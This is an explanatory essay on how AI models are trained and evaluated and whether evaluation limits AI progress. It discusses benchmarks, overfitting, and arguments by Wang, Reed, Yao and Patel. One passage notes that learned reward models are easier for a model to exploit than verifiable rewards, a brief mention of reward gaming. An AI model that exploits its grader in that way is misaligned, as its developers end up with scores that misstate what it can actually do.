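# Is AI progress limited by evaluation, and do AI researchers simply optimise the metrics they are given?

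## How AI systems are trained, tested and compared

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Developers start with a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training process changes the weights until the output becomes useful. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, and the weights mean little to a human reader, developers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it.

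An evaluation, or eval, is any procedure for judging how well an AI system does something, from an automatic test to a customer's verdict. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, the podcast guest Florian Brand describes evals as attempts to put a number on something people want to measure. That number is called a metric. Evaluations help researchers choose between experiments day to day, can be used to grade the model during training, and help advertise the finished product.

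### Pretraining

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, and then on another 3.55 trillion with a greater emphasis on science, mathematics and programming.

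A run of that size costs too much to repeat for every new idea, so the team tried its ideas on smaller models first. To choose among them, the engineers scored each candidate on nearly 40 private collections of text kept out of training. For each token, they took the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one, so a lower score meant a better prediction. They then combined the results into one figure, weighted 50% coding, 17.5% mathematics, 17.5% other science and engineering, 10% general knowledge and 5% multilingual text. Under those weights, a gain of one unit in coding outweighs a loss of nine units in multilingual text.

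To compare two designs, the team worked out how much computing the existing design would need to match the candidate's score, then divided that by the computing the candidate had used. A result of 1.3 means the existing design would need 30% more. The result also depended on how the team measured computing. One alternative layout came out at 1.03 when they counted arithmetic operations and 0.82 when they counted training time, and they kept their existing layout.

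### Practice on graded tasks

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and reinforcement learning (RL) then trains it to carry out tasks. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An RL environment is a set of tasks together with their grader and whatever else the model needs to attempt them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Their examples of environments include an imitation of Airbnb, in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing, and a copy of Excel, in which it must build a table.

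An invented example illustrates the most common kind of task. A free calendar program showed every meeting an hour late in the week after the clocks changed. A user reported the fault, and a volunteer fixed it and added three tests, short programs that open the calendar on particular dates and check the hour it displays. To turn this into an RL environment, an engineer restores the code from before the fix, gives the model the user's report, and hides the tests. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands. When it stops, the grader runs the three new tests, which failed on the old code, and the program's older tests. All of them must pass.

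Microsoft's training algorithm has the model attempt each task many times and scores each attempt against the others. This score, called the "advantage", is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model tries the calendar task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely. If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had succeeded, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from them. Microsoft therefore filtered out tasks that the model solved less than 10% or more than 80% of the time.

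Good tasks are scarce relative to the raw material for making them. Microsoft's engineers began with 102 million proposed code changes from the public site GitHub, kept the 4.87 million linked to a reported issue that also passed other filters, and ended with 265,617 environments that worked reliably. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a commissioned task at $200 to $2,000.

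The calendar repair and a mathematics problem with a known answer are both verifiable tasks, meaning that a grader can check the result reliably and with little effort. Many qualities people want from a model, such as a helpful tone or a well-judged refusal, are harder to check. To grade these, Microsoft used a second model trained to predict which answers human raters would prefer, as well as AI judges applying written criteria. The engineers found that verifiable rewards were harder for the model to exploit.

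Developers cannot build a training environment for every task, so they rely heavily on transfer, which is improvement on tasks they neither trained on nor measured during training. Transfer between two kinds of task can run in only one direction. When Microsoft mixed science and mathematics problems into its model's coding practice, the model got better at multi-step software work, but the coding practice did not improve its science and mathematics. The finished model also scored 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, without training in any environments aimed at that kind of work. However, the test was close to its training, since the model had used a command-line tool throughout its coding practice.

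### Choosing, comparing and releasing

Mechanize, a company that builds evals and RL environments, points out in *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* that both consist of a prompt, an environment and a grader, but are used differently. A researcher could therefore use the calendar task to test a model instead of training it.

Suppose the researcher trains two versions of a model on different mixtures of data and runs both on 200 coding tasks. Version A fixes the calendar in 9 of 20 attempts and version B in 14. Over the whole set, B leads by 64% to 61%, so the researcher keeps B's mixture and drops A's. The test doesn't change any weights itself, but it affects the model through the researcher's choice of training data. According to Ege Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, a laboratory may go through hundreds of internal versions for each one it releases, and it needs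 scores on them to know whether its changes are helping. Because neighbouring versions differ so little, researchers often run each task dozens of times to separate a real gain from noise. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert estimates that laboratories work to raise their scores on about 50 priority evals and report a subset of public ones at the end.

Public evaluations are called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which different groups share to compare their systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four components of the classic form: a problem to solve, a standard dataset with separate portions for training and testing, a metric, and a public leaderboard. If the calendar task belonged to a benchmark of software repairs, it would have a third use, in publicity. The developer would run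 the finished model on the full benchmark and publish its percentage score in the launch announcement, next to its rivals' scores.

Microsoft compared its model with others on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Its model scored 52.8%, against 53.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The company also paid people to compare answers side by side on 1,276 everyday tasks, and the results were not very different. The raters preferred Microsoft's model to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred Opus 4.6 to Microsoft's model by 52% to 43%.

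A benchmark becomes saturated when the top systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used for years to test new methods, is saturated, with current methods at about 99.87% accuracy. Lambert notes that many benchmarks for language models stop being useful at lower scores, 90–95%, because some of the official answers are wrong.

Developers then release the model. Microsoft offered its model to outside developers as a public preview, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*. Deployment is the use of a model by people or firms on their own problems, outside the developer's tests, and most of those problems have no grader.

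### Held-out tests and two kinds of overfitting

The calendar task cannot do all of these jobs for the same model and still give a reliable result, because a model that has practised the repair may pass the tests by recalling a stored answer. Machine learning has an old remedy, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* summarises as splitting the data in two, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking models on the test set. Test data that developers keep out of training is called held-out data.

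Held-out data exposes overfitting to data, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones, such as calendar repairs it hasn't practised. This check fails if test items get into the training text, a problem known as contamination. It happens easily because researchers copy benchmarks and their solutions all over the web. Microsoft's engineers saw odd results from contamination, such as data meant to improve coding that also raised scores on obscure general knowledge. They removed everything from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, along with passages from elsewhere that closely matched test items. They admit that these filters are imperfect, and they also wrote private benchmarks.

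Overfitting to an evaluation is a different fault, and it can occur even if no test item enters the training data. It happens when people repeatedly use the same test to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a team has 100 versions, each of which would solve 60% of coding tasks in the long run, and tries each version once on the same 200 tasks. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If this variation is independent across versions, the best score will be about 69%. The team picks that version and reports a nine-point gain, which disappears on a fresh set of tasks.

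Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrated the danger of using it earlier. In one experiment, an analyst used a held-out set to check which individual attributes correlated with the right answer, then used the same set to score the finished classifier. The score was misleadingly high. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure.

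The practical effect is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs on which researchers had competed for years. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking, and that newer models lost less than older ones. If the models had been overfitted to the original test, the newer ones should have lost more, because their designers had had longer to adapt to it. The drop more likely came from small differences in how the two sets of pictures were collected. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers an explanation for the apparent lack of overfitting. When models are similar, chance affects their scores in similar ways, so picking the best of 100 gains much less than nine points. It is hard for outsiders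 to judge whether this also holds for language models because, as Lambert observes, laboratories do not disclose which public benchmarks they left out of development and which they worked to improve on.

### From a score to an ability

Even a clean score on fresh tasks is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The calendar's owner wants a calendar that works, but the grader checks only a handful of dates. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a measurement supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and that bolder conclusions need more of them. If the tasks are a large random sample and independent of the model, we can infer from "solved 64% of these repairs" that the model "would solve about 64% of similar repairs". To conclude that it "is good at software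 engineering", someone must also show that it also performs well on other kinds of software work and that passing tests is a fair sign of good work.

That last assumption can fail in small, irritating ways. Erdil describes asking models to build a pop-up window with a text box. The window opens, accepts text and saves it, which is what a typical test would check. But if a user selects the text by dragging the mouse and lets go just outside the window, the window closes and the text is lost.

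Some AI researchers and writers argue that models become good only at what someone can evaluate, so progress depends on good evaluations. Some of them add that laboratories cannot make these evaluations alone and need deployment as a source of test problems. Their critics reply that better-designed evaluations could provide whatever deployment does.

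## The argument, premise by premise

Zhengdong Wang's *2024 letter* (2024) is one of the fullest statements of the claim that evaluation steers AI progress. Wang wrote the essay just after working on Mariner, Google DeepMind's web-browsing agent. He starts with a disagreement between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the mathematician Terence Tao over how far solving hard mathematics problems shows that AI has a general ability to reason. Both agree that AI can solve such problems, and that a machine with that general ability would be very useful in research. Wang doubts that more talk about "capabilities" will settle such disputes. He proposes talking about evaluations instead, because both sides can at least agree on whether a model passes a test.

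### Choosing what to measure

Wang explains what is at stake with a parable. A researcher at DeepMind is comparing a model trained on Wikipedia with one trained on Reddit, a site of discussion forums, and needs a measure to plot against training progress. His first idea is to release each version to the public as it trains and track the company's share price. His boss is unenthusiastic and suggests the SAT, the American university entrance test, which gives a number, is quick to mark and has a reputation as a measure of intelligence. The Wikipedia model gets a perfect score, so the researcher releases it. It flops because people find it boring, whereas they would have loved the Reddit model.

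Wang thinks AI researchers make similar substitutions every day. One of his examples is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test whose subjects include medical procedure, farmland and moral philosophy. Anyone who understands language should do well on it, but a higher score may show only that a model has got better at questions of this kind. A researcher who relies on MMLU to choose between models is treating it almost as a definition of language understanding. According to Wang, most researchers have never defended this substitution. He suggests that they do AI research only when they choose an evaluation, and spend the rest of their time "optimizing a number".

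Wang reviews the tests that laboratories were using for memory, pictures, reasoning and computer use, and describes them as "legible, fast, and imperfect". A legible evaluation is public and gives a number, so different groups can compare their results. A fast one gives its result in time for the researcher's next decision. Wang thinks evaluations are imperfect because they have to be legible and fast. For example, the company's share price is a closer measure of what some people there want than a model's SAT score, but a researcher cannot release a new model every day and wait for the market to react.

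### What people can and cannot state

Wang's slogan, "the model does the eval", imitates a scene in the film *Moneyball* in which the manager of a baseball team ignores his scouts' complaints about a player because the player gets on base. Wang likewise wants people to set aside their impressions of a model's intelligence and ask which evaluations it passes. He draws two predictions from this.

The first premise is that "we will achieve every evaluation we can state". Wang uses "evaluation" to mean something legible and fast that is either useful in itself or a good approximation of an ability people want. His examples include proving open theorems, isolating biological effects and controlling a dexterous robot. Falling computing costs make such tests faster to run, and people keep finding ways to turn vague problems into ones with a clear objective. Once the objective is clear, Wang thinks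 any sensible choice of algorithm and data will do, because talented researchers will keep trying until something works. He says OpenAI, for example, developed its reasoning models by setting out to draw a chart on which performance rises steadily as the model uses more computation on its answers, and its researchers then found a way to produce it.

Wang's conditions make this prediction hard to refute. If models failed at some task for ten years, a defender could always reply that nobody had stated the task properly. The prediction is more informative when people have agreed on the test beforehand. Wang does make one such forecast, that models would soon saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as speeding up a piece of low-level code.

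The second prediction is that "we will fall short on every capability we struggle to state". RE-Bench tests whether a model can carry out a study of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing. But researchers struggle to describe how anyone came up with the idea of applying scaling laws to AI. Wang therefore expects confusion over whether models are automating research or just speeding up a researcher's routine work. He expects similar trouble with great novels and justice, because people disagree about what these are and often don't know what they want until they see it. Wang calls this a "Hayekian obstacle", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices emerge only as people buy and sell.

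Wang offers thin evidence for this second prediction. He points out that OpenAI's o1 was far better than its predecessor GPT-4o at mathematics, programming and science, but hardly any better at Advanced Placement English, an exam for American high-school students. But that exam gives a score, so it is an evaluation that someone has managed to state. The small gain could mean that OpenAI was working on other things.

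Wang restated his view in a 2026 podcast interview, which Dialectic's *AI's Reluctant Believer* summarises. He compared AI models to a "super laser" that solves whatever people point it at, which leaves researchers to decide where to point it. He described AI systems that improve themselves as "just some kind of meta-search", which puts off the question of what makes a good evaluation. He also argued that automating someone's tasks does not automate their job. When a tool takes over the part that people can specify, the job becomes what is left, such as judgment or being a pleasant colleague.

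Even so, Wang is an optimist. By 2025 he was emphasising computing power as the main force behind AI progress, and arguing that a slowdown would be stranger than continued progress. He now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general intellectual abilities of a person, within his lifetime. He also thinks that people will build a machine they agree is AGI before they agree on a definition. That last view is hard to reconcile with his second prediction, unless recognising an ability counts as being able to state it.

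### From measurement to deployment

Many people in AI expect AI systems to take over AI research soon, with each generation then building a better one. On this view, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at practically everything, would follow quickly. Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Three days later, Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argued that even full automation of AI research would not lead rapidly to superintelligence in other fields. In his view, a datacentre full of AI geniuses with little connection to the rest of the economy would not work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage one of America's largest companies.

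Reed first claims that it is impossible to get good at most things without practice. He then argues that AI companies lack the material for most kinds of practice. The internet contains plenty of writing about how to raise money for a company or negotiate with an armed group, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing so. Reed compares training a model on such text to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other work is in that position now. Developers might teach models to learn more from each example, but that won't help where there are no examples.

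Reed gives two reasons to doubt that a company could simulate the practice instead. The first is that an AI system working alone may be unable to tell whether it is improving. If it tried to make its successor better at becoming president of the United States, it could judge the result only by the successor's score on some "Become-POTUS eval". The second, which Reed calls more speculative, is that some of the information does not exist yet. What customers prefer becomes known only when they act in a market, which is his version of Hayek's point. An isolated system that kept raising its own scores would therefore appear to approach superintelligence, but its gains would not carry over to the outside world. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity".

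Reed illustrates the problem with Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, and by about the fifth minute the plan is useless because the other players have done something else. The example illustrates the worry well, but one player's experience can't show how an AI system would do after millions of practice games. AlphaZero supports Reed on the need for practice, but it doesn't show that practice must come from the outside world. It got its games by playing against itself on DeepMind's computers, which was possible because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner.

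Reed concedes some important exceptions in his notes. An AI company can be its own customer for programming, and to some extent for marketing, communications and legal work. It could also rebuild parts of the economy, such as by opening factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed replies that this would be slow and expensive, and that progress would still depend on the company's involvement in the real economy. That is reasonable, but it leaves him with a narrower claim, that an AI company would need real work to learn from, though some of that work could take place on its own premises.

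If Reed is right, the current focus of AI policy on automated AI research and on models that companies use internally before release may be misplaced. He thinks progress would look more like slowly finding customers and collecting data than like a datacentre improving itself in private. Organisations with data on real activities would have more bargaining power than they realise. He gives Ukraine as an example of a country already using that power, and suggests that Europe's record in science and industry could give it a similar advantage. AI companies might take over whole industries, one at a time, to get the data. Reed does not rule out superintelligence, and he does not expect the world to look normal in 50 years.

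### The argument in five steps

Wang's and Reed's essays together suggest the following argument:

1. Researchers optimise clear metrics.
2. Models gain little on tasks that developers have neither trained them on nor measured.
3. Most valuable work lacks an adequate measure.
4. Nobody can make such measures inside a laboratory.
5. Therefore, progress on most valuable work waits on deployment.

Reed's own version is mainly about a shortage of problems to practise on, whereas Wang writes about a shortage of measures. The two are closely related, because a practice task in reinforcement learning needs both a problem and a grader. The conclusion also assumes that feedback from deployment is good enough to learn from.

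**Researchers optimise clear metrics.** The writers who discuss this premise rarely dispute it. Wang says of researchers that "they just wanna optimize", and Reed quotes him with approval. Jason Wei's *Successful language model evals* (2024) describes evaluations as incentives for the research community, and Wei argues that a key job of a team's leader is to dictate which one to optimise. Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, writes in *The Second Half* (2025) that for decades researchers invented methods that raised benchmark scores, then made harder benchmarks and started again. The methods got most of the credit. Yao notes that the paper introducing the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, had over 160,000 citations, while the report on its main benchmark had about 1,300. Wang and Yao draw on their own experience of this work, not on a systematic study.

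**Models gain little on tasks that developers have neither trained them on nor measured.** Reed needs this premise because if practice in programming made models good at everything else, it wouldn't matter that other work was hard to measure. His main evidence is that AI abilities are "jagged", meaning very uneven across tasks that seem similarly hard to people. For example, he says some systems can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also relies on Mechanize's account of how it builds RL environments, in which one engineer spends a week on a single failure in a leading model. Reed asks whether developers expect to go on solving week-long problems all the way to superintelligence. But he acknowledges in a note that Mechanize appears to expect RL to produce broader abilities, much as pretraining did.

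Reed then quotes Wang as observing that developers "used to get bundles of capabilities" as models grew, but now have to work to unlock each one. Reed repeated the attribution when he recorded the essay in August 2026. Wang did write something close to this, but he was reporting what "AI doubters" say, and he answered them with an analogy from the research firm SemiAnalysis. After processor clock speeds stopped rising, engineers kept improving performance by other means, such as putting several cores on one chip, but anyone who measured progress by clock speed would have thought it had ended. Wang thinks that AI researchers find new ways to make progress in the same way.

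His reply doesn't answer part of the doubters' complaint, since each new route may take separate work. But Wang doesn't accept that this is a sign of failing progress. Elsewhere in the letter he quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how the company taught Claude to operate a computer. Claude could already interpret images, and according to Amodei it needed little extra training to choose where to click on a screenshot. Amodei called this a good example of generalization. Wang's letter therefore gives little support to the premise that models gain little beyond their training.

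Yao goes further and says that RL "finally generalizes", which is close to the opposite of Reed's view. He argues that the same recipe now works for software engineering, creative writing, competition mathematics and operating a computer. The recipe combines language pretraining, large amounts of data and computing power, and reasoning before acting. Yao writes that a method designed for one task might raise the score by 5%, while OpenAI's next general model raises it by 30% without being designed for that task. The figures are illustrative, and a model not designed for a task may still have been trained on similar ones.

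*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, is closer to Reed's view. Patel infers what laboratories believe from what they do. The laboratories pay for environments in which AI models practise using web browsers and building financial models in Excel. He argues that they would hardly need to if they expected models to learn these skills on the job. This is suggestive, but Patel also considers that it may be more efficient to teach a common skill once, during training, than to have each copy of the model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks that most jobs also require knowledge particular to one company.

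**Most valuable work lacks an adequate measure.** Yao supports something like this premise with what he calls the "utility problem". By April 2025 AI had beaten most people on the SAT and the bar exam and reached gold-medal level in international olympiads, yet he could see little effect on GDP. He suggests the root cause may simply be that tests differ from real work in basic ways.

A typical test differs from real work in two ways. The model works alone in the test, whereas a customer and a customer service agent talk throughout. The test also treats tasks as independent. A researcher with 500 test tasks runs the model on each one separately and averages the results, but a software engineer at Google works through tasks in order and gets better as she learns the company's code. A test with independent tasks can't reward this kind of learning, so researchers have less reason to build models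 that do it. Yao says that both assumptions persist out of habit, and that they did little harm while models were weak because making a model more intelligent generally made it more useful too.

Patel describes a different difficulty, the cost of training a model for every small task. At a dinner, a biologist told him and an AI researcher that she had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher replied that this was a standard image-recognition problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute that, but he thinks it misses why people are worth employing. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and tomorrow she will have a different small task. Building a separate training process for each one wouldn't be worth the money. In such cases, someone could make an adequate measure, but nobody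 has enough reason to.

Wang's examples, such as great novels and just decisions, are harder because people don't agree on what a good measure would be. He thinks that with some human creativity, people will find clear measures for a wider range of problems, and he doesn't claim that most valuable work is this hard to measure. Reed does claim this about most work outside programming, though he admits that his view of what data AI companies have is partly a guess.

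**Nobody can make such measures inside a laboratory.** Of these writers, only Reed argues for this at length. Yao instead wants researchers to invent evaluations that resemble real work, use the existing recipe to solve them, and add new methods where the recipe falls short. He mentions two benchmarks that already involve a real or simulated person. In tau-bench, a simulated user talks to the model, so a laboratory can run the whole test itself. Chatbot Arena is closer to deployment in one respect, because real people compare the answers of different models. Yao's proposal therefore doesn't require Reed's conclusion, but it may need some help from outside the laboratory.

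**Therefore, progress on most valuable work waits on deployment.** Reed's conclusion follows from Wang's view only if we add that measures made inside the laboratory are inadequate. If researchers optimise clear metrics, and models fall short wherever nobody can state one, then progress waits on better measures. Those could come from customers, but they could also come from experts hired by a laboratory or from a cleverly designed test.

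Wang's parable gives Reed some support, because the market would have picked the right model when the SAT picked the wrong one. But the researcher had a practical reason for wanting a test, since Wang says that watching which model users prefer is possible but too slow for effective research. For some kinds of work, deployment would be slower still. Readers may take decades to decide whether a novel is a classic, and giving more people access to the model that wrote it would not speed that up much. Wang's Hayekian obstacle can therefore slow a company that has deployed its models as well as one that keeps them in a datacentre.

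Reed names Patel as a predecessor who wrote of the necessity of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". But in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel used the phrase for something that might happen once developers had solved continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. Copies of one model would do many different jobs and pool what they learned, so the model would in effect learn every job at once. In Patel's account, the ability to learn comes first and wide deployment makes it powerful. Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could even develop that ability, because it would have no real problems on which to compare learning methods.

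By December Patel was calling continual learning the main driver of improvement after AGI, but he also expected diminishing returns from deployment. He suggested that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, and the next 1,000 would learn less. If that is right, a company might get most of what it needs from a modest number of deployments in each field, without the spread throughout the economy that Reed has in mind.

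## What it means for evaluation to limit progress

People who say that evaluation limits AI progress may mean any of three things:

- **Necessity:** researchers can't make progress on an ability without a good evaluation of it.
- **Sufficiency:** once researchers have a good evaluation, progress follows.
- **Scarcity:** good evaluations are what AI research is shortest of, so one more would help more than the same money spent on computing power, data or new ideas.

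Wang predicts that models will fall short wherever people struggle to state what they want, which is a form of necessity, and that people will achieve every evaluation they can state, which is a form of sufficiency. Anyone who advises AI companies to look for better evaluations before anything else is assuming scarcity, which doesn't follow from necessity. A bakery can't make bread without flour, but if it has plenty of flour and only one small oven, it needs a second oven to make more bread.

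A field that advanced without a good evaluation would show that evaluation isn't necessary for progress, and one that had a good evaluation for years but got nowhere would show that it isn't sufficient. It is harder to test whether evaluation is the scarcest input, because that requires comparing it with the others. Ideally, a laboratory would give four similar teams an extra $10 million each, to spend on evaluations, computing power, data and new methods respectively, and then compare their models on work that none of the teams had measured. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the evidence comes from history, researchers' complaints and what laboratories pay for.

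Whether progress needs evaluation also depends on what counts as an evaluation. If a researcher's own impression of a demonstration counts, the need is almost trivially true, since nobody can pursue an improvement they cannot notice. The more interesting claim is that progress needs a formal evaluation, with an agreed task and metric.

### Speech recognition and translation

AI researchers worked without formal evaluations for a long time. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers recall when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave them "patient money" without asking for particular results in return. They showed their work in small demonstrations, and one remembers the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?" The field was small enough that everyone knew each other and could argue about progress in person.

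John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, as Liberman recounts in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a pioneer of speech recognition. In 1969 Pierce published a letter attacking speech recognition, complaining that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from it. Most American companies and universities then left the field or retreated to narrow problems, such as recognising isolated words from one speaker.

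Jelinek joined IBM in 1972. His group there answered Pierce by comparing methods on fixed training and test data, using automatically calculated scores. Charles Wayne adopted the idea when he started a speech programme at DARPA in 1986, and it became known as the common task method. Every group in the programme worked on the same task, with the same data and metric.

The standard metric for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says 20 words and the system gets one wrong, leaves one out and adds one, the rate is 3/20, or 15%.

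Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But shared tasks made it easier for new groups to join, and gave DARPA evidence of gradual progress that it could use to justify funding for decades, even without a hit product. In 2010 Liberman wrote that many small improvements had made speech recognition and translation workable in many applications "without any major breakthroughs". Regular testing spread to the rest of language research. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that few papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but almost all had one a decade later.

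This is good evidence that formal evaluation helped, but DARPA also paid for the research and supplied shared recordings, including those in TIMIT, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes as an influential benchmark. Church and Hestness think no other sort of programme could have won American funding at the time. If they are right, formal evaluation helped partly because officials would not have funded the research and recordings without it.

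Progress was also slow. Automatic systems did not match professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations until about 2017, when the systems' error rate was 5.8% and the transcribers' was 5.9%. That was about 30 years after Wayne's programme began, and by then deep neural networks had replaced the methods his researchers had spent years refining.

### Chess and protein structure

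Chess programmers have always had a clear metric. A program wins, draws or loses, and its results against rated players give it a rating. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could choose its moves by searching ahead, but no program beat the world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on specially built chips, while Deep Thought, its predecessor from the late 1980s, examined fewer than a million. For most of those 47 years, programmers needed faster computers much more than they needed a better metric.

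A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 1994 researchers started a contest, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP), to test how well computers could predict the shape from the chain. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined but not yet published. Contestants submit predictions, which the organisers compare with the experimental results. Because nobody can train on the answers or test many versions against them, CASP avoids the contamination and overfitting that affect public AI benchmarks.

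CASP's main metric, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100. The organisers lay the predicted shape over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place. They do the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and average the four percentages. A prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances scores 70. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a structure found by experiment.

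On the hardest proteins, which resembled no known structure, the best team's typical score stayed around 40 or lower for the decade up to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018. A redesigned AlphaFold reached 87 in 2020, with a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, which Freiesleben and Zezulka describe as the first Nobel for benchmark-driven research.

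If sufficiency means that progress follows within a few years, CASP refutes it. Contestants had a clear and trustworthy metric for 26 years before the breakthrough in 2020, and between contests they could practise on published structures. Meanwhile, biologists enlarged the public archive of known structures from a few thousand to about 170,000, and researchers in other fields developed deep learning and the chips to run it. The breakthrough did come eventually, but a claim that allows any length of delay is almost impossible to refute and gives little help to anyone deciding what to fund. CASP did give biologists proof that AlphaFold worked, so they didn't have to take DeepMind's word for it.

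### ImageNet

The ImageNet contest looks like a better case for sufficiency, because the breakthrough came only two years after it began in 2010. The contest used about a million pictures in 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses at each test picture and made an error if none was right. The winners' error rates were 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Neural networks soon took over the contest, and by 2015 the best error rate was below 4%.

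The main idea was much older. In 1989 Yann LeCun had trained a convolutional network, the same general type, to read handwritten digits. But Krizhevsky and his colleagues had the contest's labelled training pictures, over a million of them, and graphics chips made for video games. They used two of those chips to train a network of 60 million weights in about six days.

ImageNet was therefore both an evaluation and a dataset, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. If the organisers had released the same test with only 10,000 training pictures, a network as large as AlexNet would probably have memorised them and done badly on new ones. If they had released all the pictures but held no contest, AlexNet might have worked just as well, but its designers would have found it harder to convince people who had spent years on other methods.

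### Datasets and algorithms

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, tried to separate the role of data from that of ideas in his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*. For each of six celebrated AI breakthroughs, he noted when the main algorithm had appeared and when a suitable dataset had become available.

| Breakthrough | Dataset | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of read speech, 1994 | Spoken newspaper articles, 1991 | Statistical model of sound sequences, 1984 |
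| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | Search method for games, 1983 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, 2005 | Translation from word statistics, 1988 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 8.6 million documents, updated 2010 | Method for combining specialised models, 1991 |
| Near-human object recognition, 2014 | ImageNet, 2010 | Convolutional network, 1989 |
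| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Collection of over 50 Atari games, 2013 | An early form of reinforcement learning, 1992 |

On average, the breakthrough came about 18 years after the algorithm but less than three years after the dataset. Wissner-Gross suggested that AI might advance much faster if people put more effort into creating good datasets.

The pattern is striking, but six famous successes can't show how many datasets led to no breakthrough. Protein structure prediction would not have fitted the pattern, because biologists opened their archive of structures in 1971, decades before the breakthrough. Wissner-Gross also dated algorithms and datasets inconsistently, in a way that favours datasets. He dated each algorithm by its first appearance, but dated Watson's documents by their latest update, although many came from Wikipedia, which began in 2001. Using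 2001 would raise the average wait between dataset and breakthrough from 2.7 years to 4.2. Google collected its translation text in the same year as its breakthrough, which suggests that the team gathered the data because it already had a method that could use them. The comparison also leaves out computing power, which grew enormously during each long wait between algorithm and breakthrough.

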